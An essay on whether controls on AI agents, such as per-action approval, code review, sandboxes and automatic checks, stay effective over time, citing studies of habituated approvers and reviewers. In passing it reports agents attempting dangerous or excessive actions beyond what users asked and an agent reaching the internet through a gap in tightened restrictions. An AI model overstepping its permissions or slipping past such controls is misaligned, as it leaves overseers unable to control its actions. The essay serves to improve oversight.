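Tighter controls help only if they work and only while people follow them, whether the company adopted them after an incident or a lawsuit. They may also slow down important work. Researchers have studied all of this for ordinary safety and security, but for agents the only good evidence is about approval rules.

### How organisations forget

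Cyert and March expected a repair to last because it becomes part of the routine. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that the concern for safety that follows a serious error fades. They developed their theory from NASA's loss of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on drug companies.

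Of 146 drug companies, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Those 48 companies then applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. The extra caution later declined as other goals took over again, which led to new errors. Staff turnover, new leaders and impatient investors can all cause this decline. Polidoro, in *Never Again… Until Next Time*, says the most common cause is complacency, in which people start to think another error is improbable after a long period without one.

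Patents and articles show what a company is concentrating on, but not whether it has kept a particular safety rule. A drug company could lose interest in safety and still run every test it introduced after the error. A rule requiring someone to read each of an agent's requests is more vulnerable, because it depends on that person staying interested.

### What happens to approval rules

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

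A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

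The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so real users may be more careful. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss about 59%. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two figures therefore compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check.

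An approval rule can stay in force while the review behind it becomes less careful. Suppose a bank requires an engineer to approve every command an agent runs. The engineer reads each command in the first week, but by the third month clicks "allow" without reading. The software still stops the agent until someone clicks, and the log still records a name and time for every approval. An auditor who checked the settings and the log would find the bank fully compliant.

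Users can also switch the requests off. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or turned off approval requests for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the survey respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing. However, 76.6% of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they are mostly careless about requests that matter little, but the results from Anthropic's testers are a reason to doubt this.

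### Do reviewers of agents' code become less careful?

Amazon's temporary 90-day rules relied on a second person reviewing each change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for open-source projects, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Changes didn't get smaller over the period. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

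Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers comment less when they find fewer problems. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the agents' code quality, so the results are consistent with reviewers paying less attention but don't establish it.

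### Are experienced users watching in a better way?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic suggests that experienced users monitor the work and step in when it goes wrong, which could be more useful than approving every step.

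This is a reasonable defence of people who stop approving each action, and 69.2% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents. According to a more sceptical headline in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still let 91% of turns run without interruption.

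It is also unclear whether they interrupt at better moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Those interruptions help get the job done, but they may rarely have prevented harm. Interrupting also doesn't help if the agent deletes a database before the user notices.

Less oversight can still be sensible if the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

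### Do security controls prevent breaches?

Simply comparing firms can make security controls look harmful, because firms buy more controls after an attack and firms that attract attackers buy more to begin with. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used data from a compulsory Israeli government survey and found that each extra control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher probability that a firm had dealt with an attack in the past year.

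To get round this, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many controls a firm has but is otherwise unconnected to whether it is attacked. Israel's cyber directorate had issued security guidance in June 2017. Of the 993 surveyed firms that knew about it, 384 said they had implemented it fully. The survey covered attacks from 2019 at the earliest, so firms that followed the guidance probably had their controls in place before those attacks.

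The calculation has two steps. Allowing for size, industry and use of the internet, firms that implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six basic controls, such as strong passwords, two-factor login and up-to-date software. The published estimates imply that these firms were also about 5.8 points less likely to have dealt with an attack. If the controls caused that whole difference, their effect is:

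−5.8 ÷ 15.4 = −0.38, or a fall of 38 percentage points

For large firms with high revenues that sold online and used cloud services, this means a fall from 80% to 42%. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.09), and the 95% interval calculated from its standard error runs from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5.

A bigger doubt is that the controls may not explain the whole difference. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the guidance as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and assume that vigilance prevents attacks only by leading firms to adopt controls. But among firms that had all six controls, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance dealt with an attack, compared with 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since some firms in the second group may have added their controls after an attack. Another possible explanation is that vigilant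 firms use the same controls better, as Angst and colleagues' research on hospitals would suggest. In that case, the 38 points include the effect of vigilance, and a firm that bought the controls and then neglected them would gain less.

Gandal and colleagues also acknowledge that some firms may have followed the guidance because of an attack. They argue that this makes their estimate too small. On balance, the controls probably do reduce attacks, but the 38-point figure is too uncertain to use in a budget.

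### Is it too late to invest after a breach?

Kwon and Johnson (2014) distinguished security investments that hospitals made before a breach from those they made afterwards. According to the summary by Gandal and colleagues, hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have a later one. Kwon and Johnson used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor such as early investment changes the rate of breaches.

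This is discouraging for anyone who relies on incidents to improve security, because a company that tightens its controls after an incident is by definition investing late. But hospitals that invest early may also be better run in other ways, which would make early investment look more effective than it is. Late investment may also still help. A hospital that has just had a breach has to choose between investing now and not investing, and a comparison with hospitals that invested earlier doesn't show which is better.

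### The evidence for agents

Nobody seems to have followed a large group of companies to see whether those that tightened their agents' permissions or approval rules had fewer incidents afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with individual users.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another relied on an automated review. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

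The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, about 40%, compared with roughly 60% for the group that approved each action and 54% for the automated review. A company that counted written rules would have wrongly judged this group the best protected. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

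Human approval performed much worse in Anthropic's test than in Yan's. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while its automatic check blocked 89%. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the worse result is that some of Anthropic's testers made more than 50 decisions, while Yan's participants made only 18.

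The automatic check has weaknesses too, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, according to Anthropic's earlier post. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It began making the check the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026, while leaving it optional at first for large organisations. The new default requires fewer human approvals than the old one, but it blocked more than six times the share of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

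Reports of failures are weak evidence of whether tighter controls work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. We can't tell how much that setting increases the risk without knowing how many sessions used it and caused no damage.

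### Can security measures harm patients?

*Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) used difference-in-differences to study 3,025 US hospitals between 2012 and 2016. After a data breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an EKG, a test of the heart's electrical activity, according to Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019). Guidelines recommend an EKG within ten minutes. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points, according to a passage quoted by HIPAA Journal. The higher figure means 36 more deaths per 10,000 heart attacks, enough to cancel about a year's progress in treatment.

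The researchers blame the security changes because waiting times and deaths kept rising for about three years after a breach, and hospitals and regulators need time to investigate and introduce new measures. These include longer passwords, extra login steps and computers that log staff out sooner, each of which can delay a doctor or nurse who needs a patient's record.

But the study didn't identify which measures caused the delays, as Johnson acknowledged. Nor do the figures show that the slower tests caused the deaths. Other effects of a breach could also build up over several years. An earlier working paper, *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), suggested that the cost of repairs might take money away from patient care. Hospitals may also spend more on their image. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising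 Expenditures* (2019) found that a breach was associated with 64% higher annual advertising spending (95% interval: 7% to 252%). Breached hospitals in that study were more likely to be large, urban teaching hospitals, where care may already have been changing at a different rate.

Lee and Choi (2021), in *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, found no significant change in the productivity of Californian hospitals for three years after a breach. This only slightly weakens the earlier finding, because the study covered just 31 breaches and measured productivity in money, a measure that a delay of two or three minutes in an emergency room would hardly affect.

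New security steps plausibly slowed urgent care, but the number of deaths they caused is much less certain. For agents, the harm from waiting for approval also depends on how urgent the task is. A customer can usually wait an hour for a refund, but an agent that passes urgent test results to a doctor shouldn't have to wait for a supervisor's approval. Johnson suggests giving hospital staff a "break glass" option for immediate access in an emergency. A company could do the same for an agent's urgent tasks and review each use afterwards.

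Tighter controls can use computing power and slow work down. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic says that staff at business customers who use its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes, which suggests that waiting for approvals reduces output considerably. But the most productive engineers may have been the most eager to switch to the check.

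### Do bans lead to shadow agents?

A company can avoid most of these costs by banning agents, but it then loses their benefits. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 10% of respondents said their organisation prohibited agents and 23% reported shadow use. Bans often "drive activity underground", according to the survey report.

The figures don't show this. The 10% and the 23% chose different answers to a single question about how far their organisation had adopted agents, and the published shares of all the answers add up to 100%, so no respondent is counted in both. Someone whose employer banned agents but whose colleagues used them anyway had to choose one answer, so the survey can't show how often bans and shadow use occur together. Shadow use can also happen without a ban, for example when an employee installs an agent because the company has no policy or because getting approval takes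 a month.

Researchers could test the claim with a difference-in-differences study of companies with and without bans, using network records because employees may hide unapproved agents. The claim is still plausible because people avoid controls that slow them down. Anthropic reports that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted the automatic check because constant permission requests were pushing engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

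### Which controls need people to keep paying attention?

When a company chooses a control, it should ask what the agent could do if everyone stopped paying attention to it.

| Control | What people must keep doing | If they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Read every request | Dangerous actions go ahead with an approval on record |
| Daily log review | Read the log and follow up | Damage continues unnoticed |
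| Second reviewer for code | Inspect each change | Bad changes reach live systems |
| Sandbox | Update it when the agent needs new access | The agent stays confined, but some work stops |
| Hourly limit on refunds | Decide whether to restart the agent | The agent stays stopped |
| Expiring credentials | Renew them for agents still in use | The agent loses access |
| No right to delete live data | Nothing, unless someone restores the right | The agent still can't delete it |

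Neglecting the first three gives the agent more freedom, while neglecting the others leaves it at least as restricted as before. The others should therefore last longer after an incident, unless someone removes them because they are inconvenient. They still need maintenance. Anthropic notes that every new capability needs configuring in a sandbox. Organisations also have to build them correctly. In September, OpenAI's agent got onto the internet through a gap in restrictions the company had already tightened.

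Controls that need little attention can also make human approval work better by reducing the number of decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code made 84% fewer permission requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox. The same reduction would leave a supervisor who faces 200 requests a day with 32. A company could then reserve approvals for irreversible actions, such as sending a large payment.

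The company could also check whether supervisors are still reading the requests. Once a month, it could insert a fake request that no careful person would approve, with the action disabled, and record whether each supervisor refuses it. If fewer supervisors refuse over time, managers will know that reviews are becoming less careful, which they could not have learned from the approval log.
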